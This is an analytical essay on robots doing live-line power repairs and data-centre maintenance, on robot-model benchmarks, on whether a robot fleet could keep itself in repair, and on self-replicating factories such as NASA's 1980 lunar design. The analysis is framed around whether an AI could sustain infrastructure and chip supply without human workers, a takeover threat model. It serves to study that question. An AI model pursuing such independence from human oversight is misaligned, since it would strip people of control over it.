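Utilities often repair local power lines without switching them off, so customers don't lose power. A worker normally does this from a raised bucket, wearing several layers of protective gear, within reach of wires at 10,000 volts. Chinese utilities have begun sending up a two-armed robot instead.

*State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance* (State Grid Ningdong Power Supply Company, 2026) describes one such job, in which a robot attached a device to keep birds away on each of two poles. Workers first checked the robot, its tools and the insulating equipment, then raised the robot on an insulated bucket truck. Operators controlled the whole process from a terminal. The robot located the mounting point on the cross-arm, the horizontal bar that holds the wires, and its arms picked up, positioned and attached the device. The robot replaced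 the worker in the bucket, but the rest of the crew still had to be there.

The same division of labour appears elsewhere. In Heilongjiang province, specialists on the ground use a tablet to control robots that connect new lines, trim branches and replace surge arresters, which protect equipment from lightning and other voltage spikes. The first went to work in Qitaihe in early 2026, and nine of the province's power units now use them, according to *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The province plans to give robots the most dangerous tasks and keep people as remote operators and supervisors. CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) describes another utility's first live-line job with a robot, done in the cold at about 3,000 metres in the Gannan highlands.

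Most of these jobs were planned. China Daily's *'Black technology' ensures power grid security during peak summer period* (2025) describes another planned job, in which a robot stripped, welded and checked cables during the renovation of a substation in Zhenjiang. In Taizhou, another robot tests the insulators that keep a wire's current from reaching its tower. China Daily reports that it almost halved the time for a job that had taken more than an hour, but the utility had switched off the line. Trials on live lines have since begun. North American companies also have robots for repetitive jobs. PLP (2026), which makes power-line hardware, describes machines that install spacers between wires and attach markers that birds can see.

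The best example of an emergency repair is again from Zhenjiang, where staff used a robot to replace a damaged insulator on a 10-kilovolt line at 5 am on 25 August 2025. The job took 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). The robot can find the wires and plan its own movements, while an operator directs it from the ground with a handheld terminal. The company had done more than 50 live-line jobs by the end of July, but the August repair was the robot's first that summer, so people presumably did most or all of the others.

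These accounts come from utilities and state media, and they describe successes. A failure rate would be much more informative. Several utilities were still announcing their first robot job in the spring of 2026, which suggests that the practice is new.

### What China plans to buy

State Grid plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan, according to unnamed sources cited by Li in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* (Jiemian News). Yang, relaying the report in the South China Morning Post, converts this to about $1 billion.

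| Type of robot | Number planned | Budget (yuan) | Budget per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, for inspection | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 |
| Two-armed, for handling equipment and responding to faults | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 |
| Humanoid, for live-line work | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million |

The remaining billion yuan is for research and training. The table lists planned purchases rather than robots already at work, and the large orders are due in the second half of the year. Even if all 5,000 inspection robots went to substations, there would be only about one for every 20 of the country's roughly 100,000 substations, and some of the robots are for power lines and mountain terrain.

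The prices help show which jobs utilities can afford to automate. Li puts the cost of a human inspector at about 300,000 yuan a year, the same as the budget for one four-legged robot. The budget for one humanoid would pay an inspector for almost 17 years. At that price, the humanoids would take a long time to pay for themselves in saved wages, so State Grid may be buying them partly to learn how to use them, or to keep people away from high voltages.

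The plan calls for robots to reach 30% "penetration" in key regions in 2026 and more than 80% in 2027, with mostly autonomous operations by 2030. Li doesn't define penetration. If it means the share of sites with at least one robot, a utility could reach 80% and still send a crew for nearly every repair. State Grid's earlier programme gives some idea of the pace. It signed a deal with Deep Robotics in 2023 covering more than 1,000 substations, and had passed 600 deployment projects by 2025.

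The amount of work is large by comparison. Hunan Daily reports about 90,000 live-line jobs a year in Hunan alone, without saying that robots did any of them. At one job per crew each working day, that would take about 360 crews of four, or some 1,400 people. This rough estimate leaves out work done with the power off. In the United States, more than 100,000 people work as power line installers and repairers.

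### Robots in data centres

Data centres have used machines to fetch backup tapes for years. The newer robots in regular use mostly carry things or patrol. Meta has autonomous machines that move heavy server racks and track inventory at several sites, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers. The inventory robots can have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one.

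At a large site in Utah, Novva uses several of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots to look for overheating equipment and failing cooling systems. Jacobs explains in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* that the robots alert technicians, who make the repairs. The robots do only part of what James Waddy does on his rounds in Ashburn, because he also fixes the problems he finds.

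Repairing a network link takes more dexterity. Data travels between racks as light in glass fibres, and at each end a small plug-in device called a transceiver converts it to or from an electrical signal. A speck of dirt on the end of a fibre can make the link fail, or make it "flap", which means it works and stops at random. Hong and colleagues describe what technicians at Microsoft do about it. They start with the cheapest step and go on to the next only if the fault returns:

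1. Pull out the transceiver, wait a few seconds and push it back in. This works surprisingly often.
2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre, and inspect both. A fast link may have eight fibres in one cable, and each needs its own inspection.
3. Replace the transceiver, and then the cable, which usually means laying new fibre beside and above the racks.
4. Replace the network card or the switch.

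Physical repairs usually take days, or hours if they are urgent. Technicians can cause new faults during repairs, since moving one cable may disturb the signal in neighbouring cables.

Robots can do the first of these steps in a laboratory. In *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues built a robot that photographs the cables from two angles, works out their positions in three dimensions, and plans a path that pushes them gently aside. It then grips the transceiver by its tab and reseats it. The robot succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with real hardware. Most failures came at the edges of the switch, where the cables bunch together. The trials used a single row of cables, and real racks are often denser.

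For the second step, Hong and colleagues built a machine that detaches the fibre, cleans and inspects it, and puts everything back together. It can inspect eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and signals for human help if it can't confirm that the fibres are clean. The group was not working on laying new fibre at the time. In 2024 they described their prototypes as between Levels 2 and 3, and expected it to be many years before a whole data centre could maintain itself.

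Progress since then has been uneven. Microsoft's *CRAFT*, the web page of its robotics team, describes a robot removing and replacing every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 chips. In another demonstration, one arm parts the cables with a tool modelled on chopsticks while a second arm inserts a transceiver. But according to TechRepublic, Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the heavy cabling of the newer GB300 systems. Cabling rack after rack in a working building is much harder than replacing the connectors on one switch in a demonstration.

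The chip company Analog Devices tested a similar task under easier conditions in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026). A robot arm had to unplug a fibre cable, brush its tip on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. A person first showed it each phase about 100 times by remote control. With one camera on its wrist, the robot both gripped and reinserted the cable in 36% of trials. Adding a second camera showing the whole scene raised that to 76%, over 48 trials. Every other port on the test board was empty, because the robot's two-finger gripper was too clumsy to work among neighbouring cables.

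Success rates like these might suit a data centre with a technician nearby. If a robot fails one time in five and leaves the cable dangling, the technician has to finish the job. With nobody there, the robot would have to recognise the failure and try again without doing damage, and a single success rate doesn't measure whether it can.

Meta is testing robots in working data centres. Since June 2025, a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics has been practising on cables in Altoona, Iowa, under supervision, but they are still slower than technicians. The trials also include a Kinova arm that turns servers off and on, and ABB robots in Ohio that reseat components. One Meta worker told WIRED that a robot that could swap cables reliably might remove up to 80% of the work in some roles. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, said the field has had "a lot of pilots and demos, but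 no provable working solution."

Google is testing robots to handle hard drives and move equipment, DatacenterDynamics reports. Humanoids are further behind. Hyperscale Data began producing 30 of them for its Michigan data centre, with delivery due in the third quarter of 2026, according to the investor news service Rallies (*Hyperscale Data Begins Production of First 30 OPR-R2 Humanoids for Michigan Campus*). Their planned duties include running the building and generating training data for robot AI, but the production announcement isn't evidence that they can do either.

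So far the robots have not made much difference to staffing. An AI data centre typically has between 15 and 300 workers, according to an industry analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. The largest have more, and the article gives 1,000 permanent jobs for Meta's site in Louisiana, twice the figure Newsweek reported. For a planned data centre in Queensland, the analysts' rule of thumb implies about 700 permanent jobs, while the developers promise 1,400. Developers have a reason to promise jobs, so the lower number may be more accurate. At either number, the Queensland site would employ more people than many power stations.

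### One fault, from alarm to restored power

On 13 August 2025, the Zhenjiang utility received an alert about a fault on a 10-kilovolt line. A crew at the site found nothing wrong until they sent up a drone, which showed that a metal cross-arm had fractured, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company integrates drones for inspections* (2025).

The table shows each step from a fault of this kind to its repair, with the best that any utility described above has achieved at that step. "Automated" means machines routinely do the step without a person, and "demonstrated" means they have done it in the field under human control or supervision.

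| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Sensors notice abnormal current, a breaker opens and the control room gets an alert | Automated |
| Limit the outage | Remote switches cut off the damaged section and feed other customers by another route | Automated on some networks, a human operator elsewhere |
| Find the damage | A drone photographs the line | Automated near a drone dock, otherwise demonstrated |
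| Order the repair | Software recognises the defect and issues a work order | Automated in Huai'an, human in many places |
| Get there | A crew loads parts and tools and drives to the pole | Human |
| Prepare the site | The crew checks for hazards, sets up the truck and raises the robot | Human |
| Replace an insulator | A two-armed robot does the work under remote control | Demonstrated |
| Replace a cross-arm | Workers hold the wires clear while they change the bar | Human |
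| Restore power | Someone confirms that the work is safe, and an operator closes the switch remotely | Human check, automated switching |

Machines could handle this fault almost alone until it was time to load the truck. A self-driving truck might do the driving, but something would still have to choose the right cross-arm in the depot and get it up the pole. The robots' skills are also narrow. The cross-arm and the insulator are within arm's reach of each other on the same pole, but the robot had a procedure for only one of them.

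Larger faults need far more labour. A big substation transformer weighs hundreds of tonnes. To replace one, crews drain its oil, disconnect it, bring in a special transporter, and spend weeks installing and testing the new one. After a major storm, much of the work is clearing trees and setting new poles along blocked roads. When Hurricane Irma hit Florida in 2017, Florida Power & Light assembled more than 20,000 workers from across the United States and Canada to restore its network. By comparison, State Grid's plan for 2026 includes 3,500 robots with arms, for a grid that serves more than a billion people.

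## Could robots do the rest, and keep one another in repair?

Robots could not do the rest of this work in 2026. On tasks they haven't been trained for, the best published systems succeed about a third to four-fifths of the time, mostly indoors and with a person nearby to clear up after a failure. Nobody has publicly shown a group of robots keeping itself in repair. Researchers disagree about whether robots mainly need better control software or better hands and longer-lasting joints. If software is the main gap, an update could make thousands of existing robots useful within days, whereas someone would have to design and build new hands and joints, then test how long they last.

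### What an unplanned repair involves

Replacing the fractured cross-arm in Zhenjiang would be harder for a robot than attaching a bird guard, because the bar is heavy and its bolts may have rusted. A worker loosening a rusted bolt pulls hard on the wrench, feels the bolt start to give, and eases off before it snaps. A robot would need to combine strength and touch in the same way. Factory robots are stronger than any person, but a concrete floor holds them steady. A robot up a pole has to brace itself, and bigger motors make it heavier and harder to get up there.

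Faults also happen in awkward places. A leaking valve may sit behind a pump, where no camera has a clear view and a mechanic works by feel. The alarm usually reports a symptom, such as low pressure, which could have several causes. Finding the right one means opening covers, wiggling connectors and trying the cheapest fix first, as Microsoft's technicians do when a network link keeps dropping and reconnecting. A capable AI could do the reasoning, but it would need robot hands to gather the evidence. Storms cause many of the worst faults, so robots would often have to work in ice and mud, around wires swinging in the wind. Robots do have one big advantage, because no worker is killed if a robot touches the wrong wire.

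Dexterity depends on touch more than people tend to realise. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles several attempts and takes four times as long, although she can see the matches and still has feeling in the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

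### From camera images to movement

Many of the leading robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and an instruction and puts out movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe one that the company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. It works in a loop:

1. The model receives pictures from several cameras, along with some earlier frames, the position of each joint and an instruction such as "open the fridge door".
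2. A network with about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, relates the words to what the pictures show. Its developers started from a model that had already learned from images and text.
3. A smaller network, called the action expert, produces a short sequence of movement commands. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several passes until they form a plausible movement.
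4. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, takes new pictures and goes back to the start.

Because the loop keeps restarting, the robot can adjust if a towel slips or someone nudges the table.

Training uses recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering. Let *o* stand for the recent pictures and joint positions, *c* for the instruction, and *a* for the movement that came next in the recording. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of log *p*(*a* | *o*, *c*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to that movement. The model learns to imitate the recordings, so bad ones make it perform worse. If it is trained on both neat and clumsy shirt-folding, it tends to fold shirts less neatly than the best recordings and more neatly than the worst.

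Ai and colleagues dealt with this by labelling recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot runs, they ask it for fast, high-quality work. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model trained with these labels, but could make a model trained without labels worse. Robots can therefore learn from their own failed attempts, which are plentiful. A second model draws a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, such as with the gripper closed around the handle, because such details are hard to put into words.

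This loop has no touch sensor, so the model gets a picture of the grip and the position of the joints but no direct reading of how hard the fingers are pressing.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Four tests from 2026 give an idea of how robots do on tasks that nobody has trained them for. Physical Intelligence, LiberAI and the Chinese company X Square Robot tested their own models. X Square Robot tried WALL-OSS-1.0 on 312 tasks, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). LiberAI (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 propose 60 tasks and ran each one ten times with its model, Liber-0. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes the fourth test, in which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose AI models write code to control a simulated humanoid.

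| Model | What the test involved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Real robots, on tasks or pairings of task and robot that were new to the model | 60% to 80%, against more than 90% for many familiar tasks |
| WALL-OSS-1.0 | Real robots, with unfamiliar objects, tools and two-armed work | 55.1% |
| Liber-0 | 20 tasks of picking up and placing, 20 other handling tasks, and 20 harder or longer ones | 63.5%, 34% and 10.5% |
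| GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of nine | A simulated humanoid doing ten household and industrial tasks in new scenes, after five practice runs at each | 61 of 100 attempts |

The tests differ too much to rank the models. The figures for Liber-0 are probably the most useful for judging repairs, because most repairs resemble its hardest group of tasks. Long tasks are more likely to fail because every step has to succeed. A robot that managed each step 63.5% of the time would complete all five steps of a task about 10% of the time, which is close to that group's actual score. A robot that managed each step 96% of the time would still complete a 20-step repair only 44% of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again.

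In the simulated test, grasping was much harder than getting around. All nine models steered the humanoid through a warehouse without moving a package, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a similar split in another simulated benchmark. GPT-6 Astra briefly led because it did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, while specialised robot models were better at precise handling. Developers can combine the two kinds of model, as Google DeepMind does in Gemini Robotics, which uses one model to plan and another to move the robot.

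Better instructions help a lot too. A robot running π0.7 did part of the job after a few false starts when told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, and did much better with step-by-step coaching. One early air fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and half an hour spent rewording the task raised that to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. The air fryer wasn't wholly new to the model, since the training data included two recordings of a robot closing one, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's shorter account. The need for coaching and relevant training data would hardly matter to an AI that used robots for repairs, since it could write its own instructions and collect recordings of common repairs in advance.

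Robots do better still when developers train them for one job. In November 2026, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid sorted metal brackets into trays at two Mercedes-Benz plants with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). The robot ran Gemini Robotics 2.5, which had a few weeks of extra training first. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. In February 2026, a customer of Physical Intelligence still had a team that stepped in remotely when its robots needed help.

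Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so if the cable connecting a robot to those servers broke, the model could not control the robot to repair it. DeepMind has a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, which avoids this problem but is presumably less capable.

The published success rates also depend on human help. Understanding Robots points out that in a physical test, someone usually has to reset the task and the robot after every run. Nobody would do that in an abandoned substation. The resetting makes tests slow, so most are small. One start-up needed six robots and a day and a half for 160 trials. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot which succeeds in 90% of 70 runs could have a true success rate from 80.5% to 95.9%, at 95% confidence.

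### Bodies or brains?

Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but they aren't very useful yet. Cotra leans towards thinking that their brains hold them back more than their bodies do, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially in their hands and durability.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, goes further than Cotra and argues that hardware is not the bottleneck. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, points to what machines can do when a person controls them. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles, and surgeons have operated through robots. Binder also thinks robots can manage without very good hands. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are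 two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Robots also needn't grip tools made for people, because engineers can mount tools on the arm.

Brooks is much more pessimistic about both the training and the hands. He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text, but argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited how people hear, see or write. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of work on keeping speech intelligible over the telephone. People have never had a technology for recording, storing and replaying touch, so there is no large collection of touch data to learn from. Yet in 2025 Tesla and Figure, which both make humanoids, planned to teach robots manual skills mainly from video.

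Brooks also says that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. He expects it will take more than ten years for anyone to profitably deploy humanoids with even minimal dexterity. His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for some of the same investment, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

One reader objected that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that factory work and nursing need a very different level of dexterity. He gave the example of using touch to pull the right object out of a bag pocket he can't see into. Other readers suggested giving robots different sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks didn't object to that, because he was criticizing training from ordinary video.

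Brooks and Binder disagree less than it seems. Brooks argues against the idea that humanoids will soon do every manual job without changes to the workplace. Binder's argument requires only that robots be good enough for an industry that its owners can rearrange around them. Binder's standard is the right one for building new factories, but Brooks's is closer for emergency repairs, because the people who designed the valve behind the pump expected a human hand to reach it. Lee suggested that people could redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit cheap robots with poor hands. That would help, but someone would first have to do it at a vast number of sites.

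Some of the 2026 results help separate the limits of a robot's control software from those of its hardware. Ai and colleagues had the model π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of industrial arms and simple grippers, although its training data included no examples of that robot folding anything. It succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6% by remote control. The model was therefore about as good at this task as a person controlling the same robot. But people can nearly always fold a shirt with their own hands, so the arms, the grippers or the remote controls must account for many of the failures. The operators would surely have improved with practice, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to hardware.

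Another test favours Cotra's view. The evaluator Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright, and the model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Robocurve then added software that let the model adjust speeds and send several commands at once. According to Laurente-Ticong, the model then succeeded in all 10 attempts, in about a quarter of the time, and the computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

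DeepMind's results from July 2026 are harder to interpret. With humanlike hands, an Apollo humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. The fingers could evidently hold and turn a bulb. Screwing one in also requires lining up the threads, which people do largely by feel, so the robot may have lacked either the touch or the skill. A two-fingered gripper on another robot succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion, which fits Binder's point about split hooks, though the gripper did different tasks. DeepMind says that version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task, but even a doubling would bring the rate for screwing in a bulb to only 72%.

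Control looks like the main limit on simple handling, while poor touch probably matters more in jobs people do by feel. Wear is a separate problem. Lee said a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has ground down would not be economically viable. Binder's remote manipulators don't resolve his objection, because human technicians have always kept them working.

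### When a fleet can sustain itself

Without human technicians, robots would have to repair and replace one another. Whether a fleet could do that depends on three quantities:

- *H* is the number of hours a robot works before it is beyond repair.
- *m* is the robot labour needed to repair it, in hours per hour worked, including the labour of making spare parts.
- *B* is the robot labour needed to build a new one, in hours, including all its parts and materials.

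Over its life, a robot does *H* hours of work. The fleet spends *mH* hours repairing it, which leaves *H* − *mH*, or *H*(1 − *m*). Replacing it takes another *B* hours. So the fleet can last only if

*H*(1 − *m*) > *B*

Whatever is left over is the labour available for mending power lines, running data centres or making the fleet bigger. A fleet that only just met the condition would spend nearly all its time on itself. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the condition:

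| Illustration | *H* | *m* | *H*(1 − *m*) | *B* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable and easy to repair | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9,000 | 3,000 | Lasts, with 6,000 hours per robot to spare |
| Wears out quickly | 1,000 | 0.3 | 700 | 3,000 | Shrinks |
| Durable but usually in the workshop | 10,000 | 0.8 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Shrinks |

In the second row, each robot supplies less than a quarter of the labour needed to replace it. A thousand robots would build about 233 successors, those would build 54, and two generations later only three would be left.

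Clumsiness raises both *m* and *B*, because a robot that takes twice as long on a job uses twice the robot-hours. If the robots in the first row worked at half the speed, the fleet would still last, with 8,000 hours available and 6,000 needed, but at a third of the speed it would have only 7,000 of the 9,000 hours it needed. Failed attempts also raise *m* and *B*. A robot that succeeds 55% of the time needs 1.8 attempts per job on average, even if its failures do no damage.

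### How real robots compare

A robot's price gives a rough idea of *B*. Binder uses the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. If the whole price went to people earning that wage, it would pay for 1,000 hours of labour. Many of the people who mine metals and assemble electronics earn far less, and at $6 an hour it would pay for 5,000 hours. So *B* might be between 1,000 and 5,000 hours for robots that work as fast as people, and more for slower ones. This assumes that the factories already exist.

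Factory arms have a long record of service. The International Federation of Robotics assumes that an industrial robot lasts 12 years, or 48,000 hours at 4,000 hours a year. A fleet of robots that durable could easily keep one another in repair. But factory arms are fixed in place, so they can't go out to mend a broken power line.

Humanoid robots haven't been in use long enough for anyone to know how long they last. In 2025 Figure reported that its second-generation humanoid had logged more than 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment at a BMW plant, and that the forearm failed more often than any other part. If robots lasted only 1,250 hours, a fleet with *B* at 1,000 would need *m* to be below 0.2, and one with *B* at 5,000 would shrink even if the robots never needed repair. But Figure's figure only covers the length of a trial, and the robots may well have been able to work longer.

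We know least about *m*, because humanoid makers rarely publish how often their robots break down or how long repairs take. Lee's rough estimate was that a prototype runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days of use. If that means one breakdown every 50 working hours, and each repair takes 5 hours of robot labour, *m* is 0.1. If each repair takes 40 hours, because the robots are clumsy or have to make a new motor, *m* is 0.8. A fleet could therefore keep itself running despite frequent breakdowns if repairs were quick.

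Lee accepted something like this for a small population. He said an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with ones that broke every week, but he thinks it would need tens of millions. The size of the fleet would matter in practice, even though it isn't part of the condition, because millions of robots would be working at scattered sites and others would have to fetch the broken ones.

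Repairing robots may be easier than repairing the grid. A broken robot can be taken to a clean, well-lit bench, and its designers can give it joints that unclip and plugs that a gripper can handle. UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid already changes its own battery. Design choices like these could lower *m* well before robots can fix a leaking valve behind a pump.

Short battery life is less of a problem than it sounds, because *H* counts only working hours. A robot that runs for two hours and then charges for two does half as much in a day as one that works nonstop, so an AI would need twice as many robots. Batteries also wear out. If each lasts 1,000 charges, and each charge gives two hours of work, a robot with a 10,000-hour working life uses five, and the labour of making the replacements counts towards *m*. Supplying electricity is a smaller problem. A working humanoid draws perhaps 500 watts,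 so 200 need about as much power as one rack of AI chips.

Falls and design faults could be worse. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because doubling a robot's size multiplies the energy in its movements by about eight. Even with no people around to be hurt, a robot that fell might need repair, as might whatever it landed on. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human record for 100 metres, but the robots stopped by hitting a barrier, and one caught fire.

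Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time, according to Understanding Robots. In a fleet of identical machines, a fault like that could disable many robots within a few months, including the ones that do the repairs. A mix of designs would reduce the risk but require more kinds of spare parts.

The labour needed to build a robot also depends on which parts already exist. In Byrnes's thought experiment, the robots salvage finished parts, so assembling another one might take only a few hundred hours. If *B* is 300, even robots that last 1,250 hours could sustain a fleet with *m* as high as 0.75. An AI could keep building robots this way for as long as the world's existing motors, batteries and chips stayed usable. After that, *B* would have to include the labour of making those parts from raw materials.

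## Could machines make every replacement part, including chips?

No industry can yet make all of its own replacement parts without people, and chips are probably the hardest to make that way. In the newest chip plants, machines carry and process the silicon with hardly anyone in the room. But technicians still do much of the work of servicing those machines, and people work at every other stage from the quarry to the finished server. An AI that lost its human workers could get by for years on salvaged chips, but eventually it would need to make new ones.

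### Why making 95% of the parts isn't enough

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that an industrial system can produce. A bicycle factory that buys its steel, tyres and electricity has low closure. The world economy has complete closure, but only because billions of people work in it. Whether an AI could keep industry running without those people depends on how much closure would remain.

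A system that makes nearly all of its own parts can still stop when it runs out of the rest. A hypothetical workshop maintains 1,000 robots, of which 100 wear out each year. It makes 95% of the parts for each replacement and takes the other 5%, mostly chips and bearings, from a warehouse that holds enough for 300 robots. After three years the warehouse is empty, and the workshop can't finish any more working robots. If a tenth of the remaining robots wear out each year, fewer than half are left seven years after the warehouse runs out. If the workshop could salvage good chips and bearings from half of the worn-out robots, the warehouse would last six years instead of three.

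Growth uses up imported parts much faster. *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a proposed lunar plant that would copy itself in 90 days, using about four tonnes of components from Earth. The plan called for seven doublings. If every copy needed the same four tonnes, the first doubling would take four tonnes of imports and the seventh would take 256 tonnes.

Closure figures can also be misleading, because engineers usually measure closure by weight. If a 70-kilogram robot contains 100 grams of chips, a factory that makes everything except the chips has more than 99.8% closure by weight, but its robots can't move without them.

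### NASA's lunar factory

The best-known design for a factory with full closure came from a ten-week NASA study in the summer of 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, published the results. The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon, which would then produce 100 tonnes of its own components each year. It would work like this:

1. Robots similar to front loaders dig up lunar soil and carry it to the factory.
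2. A chemical plant separates the minerals and extracts metals and other elements.
3. A casting robot shapes plaster moulds for molten aluminium, and lasers trim the castings.
4. Other robots assemble the parts into machines, which they use to repair the factory or extend it.

The team first asked whether lunar soil contained enough of each element. For each one, they worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of new machinery:

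*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction the chemical plant extracts, which the team assumed to be 0.93. For a machine that is 30% aluminium and 1% copper, *R* is about 5 for aluminium, which makes up 6.8% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, and about 750 for copper, which makes up only 14 parts per million. The factory would have to dig 150 times as much soil for the copper as for the aluminium, even though the machine contains far less copper.

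A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry used would need 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of machinery to supply all its own materials (100% closure). The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. Either could reach 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less. Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and import the rest from Earth. An AI with no human suppliers couldn't import the rest, but it would have much better raw materials, because copper ore on Earth contains hundreds of times more copper than lunar soil does, and scrap contains even more.

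A factory with the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. In *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report, the team guessed that the factory would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. The casting robot would have to shape a mould for one part every 30 seconds. Proving that the factory could make them all would require a list of every part, which the team expected to take tens of thousands of hours. They argued instead that most machines consist of familiar things like bolts, shafts and springs, and that four basic processes could make nearly all of these. The argument is reasonable for simple parts like bolts, but it doesn't prove that the factory could make every part it needs.

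Adding machines to make missing parts could also create new gaps. If a factory can't make a certain gear, it needs a gear-cutting machine, which may contain other parts the factory can't make. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that the additions end only if each one requires, on average, fewer than one more. If a factory starts with 100 missing items and each requires another 0.5 on average, the list grows to 200. At 0.9 it grows to 1,000, and at 1 or more it never stops growing. Nobody knows the average for a real machine-run industry, or how small such an industry could be.

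The 90% to 96% closure that people sometimes quote for NASA's factory comes from earlier designs for space factories that weren't meant to copy themselves. The NASA team called the missing few percent "vitamin parts", giving microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

Electronics were the weakest part of the design. The team's estimates for the individual systems add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, excluding the plant that would make the electronics, which the appendix puts at seven tonnes. That was optimistic even for the chips of 1980, which were far simpler than today's. One extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on current AI chips, weighs more than 150 tonnes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the idea and that it never reached a laboratory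 test there.

### Raising closure in stages

A factory doesn't need to make all its own parts from the start if someone keeps supplying the missing ones. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) based a lunar plan on this idea in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. They would land about eight tonnes of equipment on the Moon, including diggers, small chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled by people on Earth.

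The first machines made on the Moon would use such poor metal that they would need to weigh 2.5 times as much as the machines that made them to do the same job. Each later generation would have better materials and make more of its own electronics, starting with simple components such as resistors, and then circuit boards for imported chips. The third generation would make 90% of its electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth everything. The fourth generation would include lithography machines containing chips from Earth, and the fifth would use those machines to print its own chips.

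Metzger and colleagues left making chips until late because the equipment is heavy and complicated. But they found that the industry couldn't import chips forever. Chips are tiny, but a growing industry would need so many that launching them would cost too much within a few decades.

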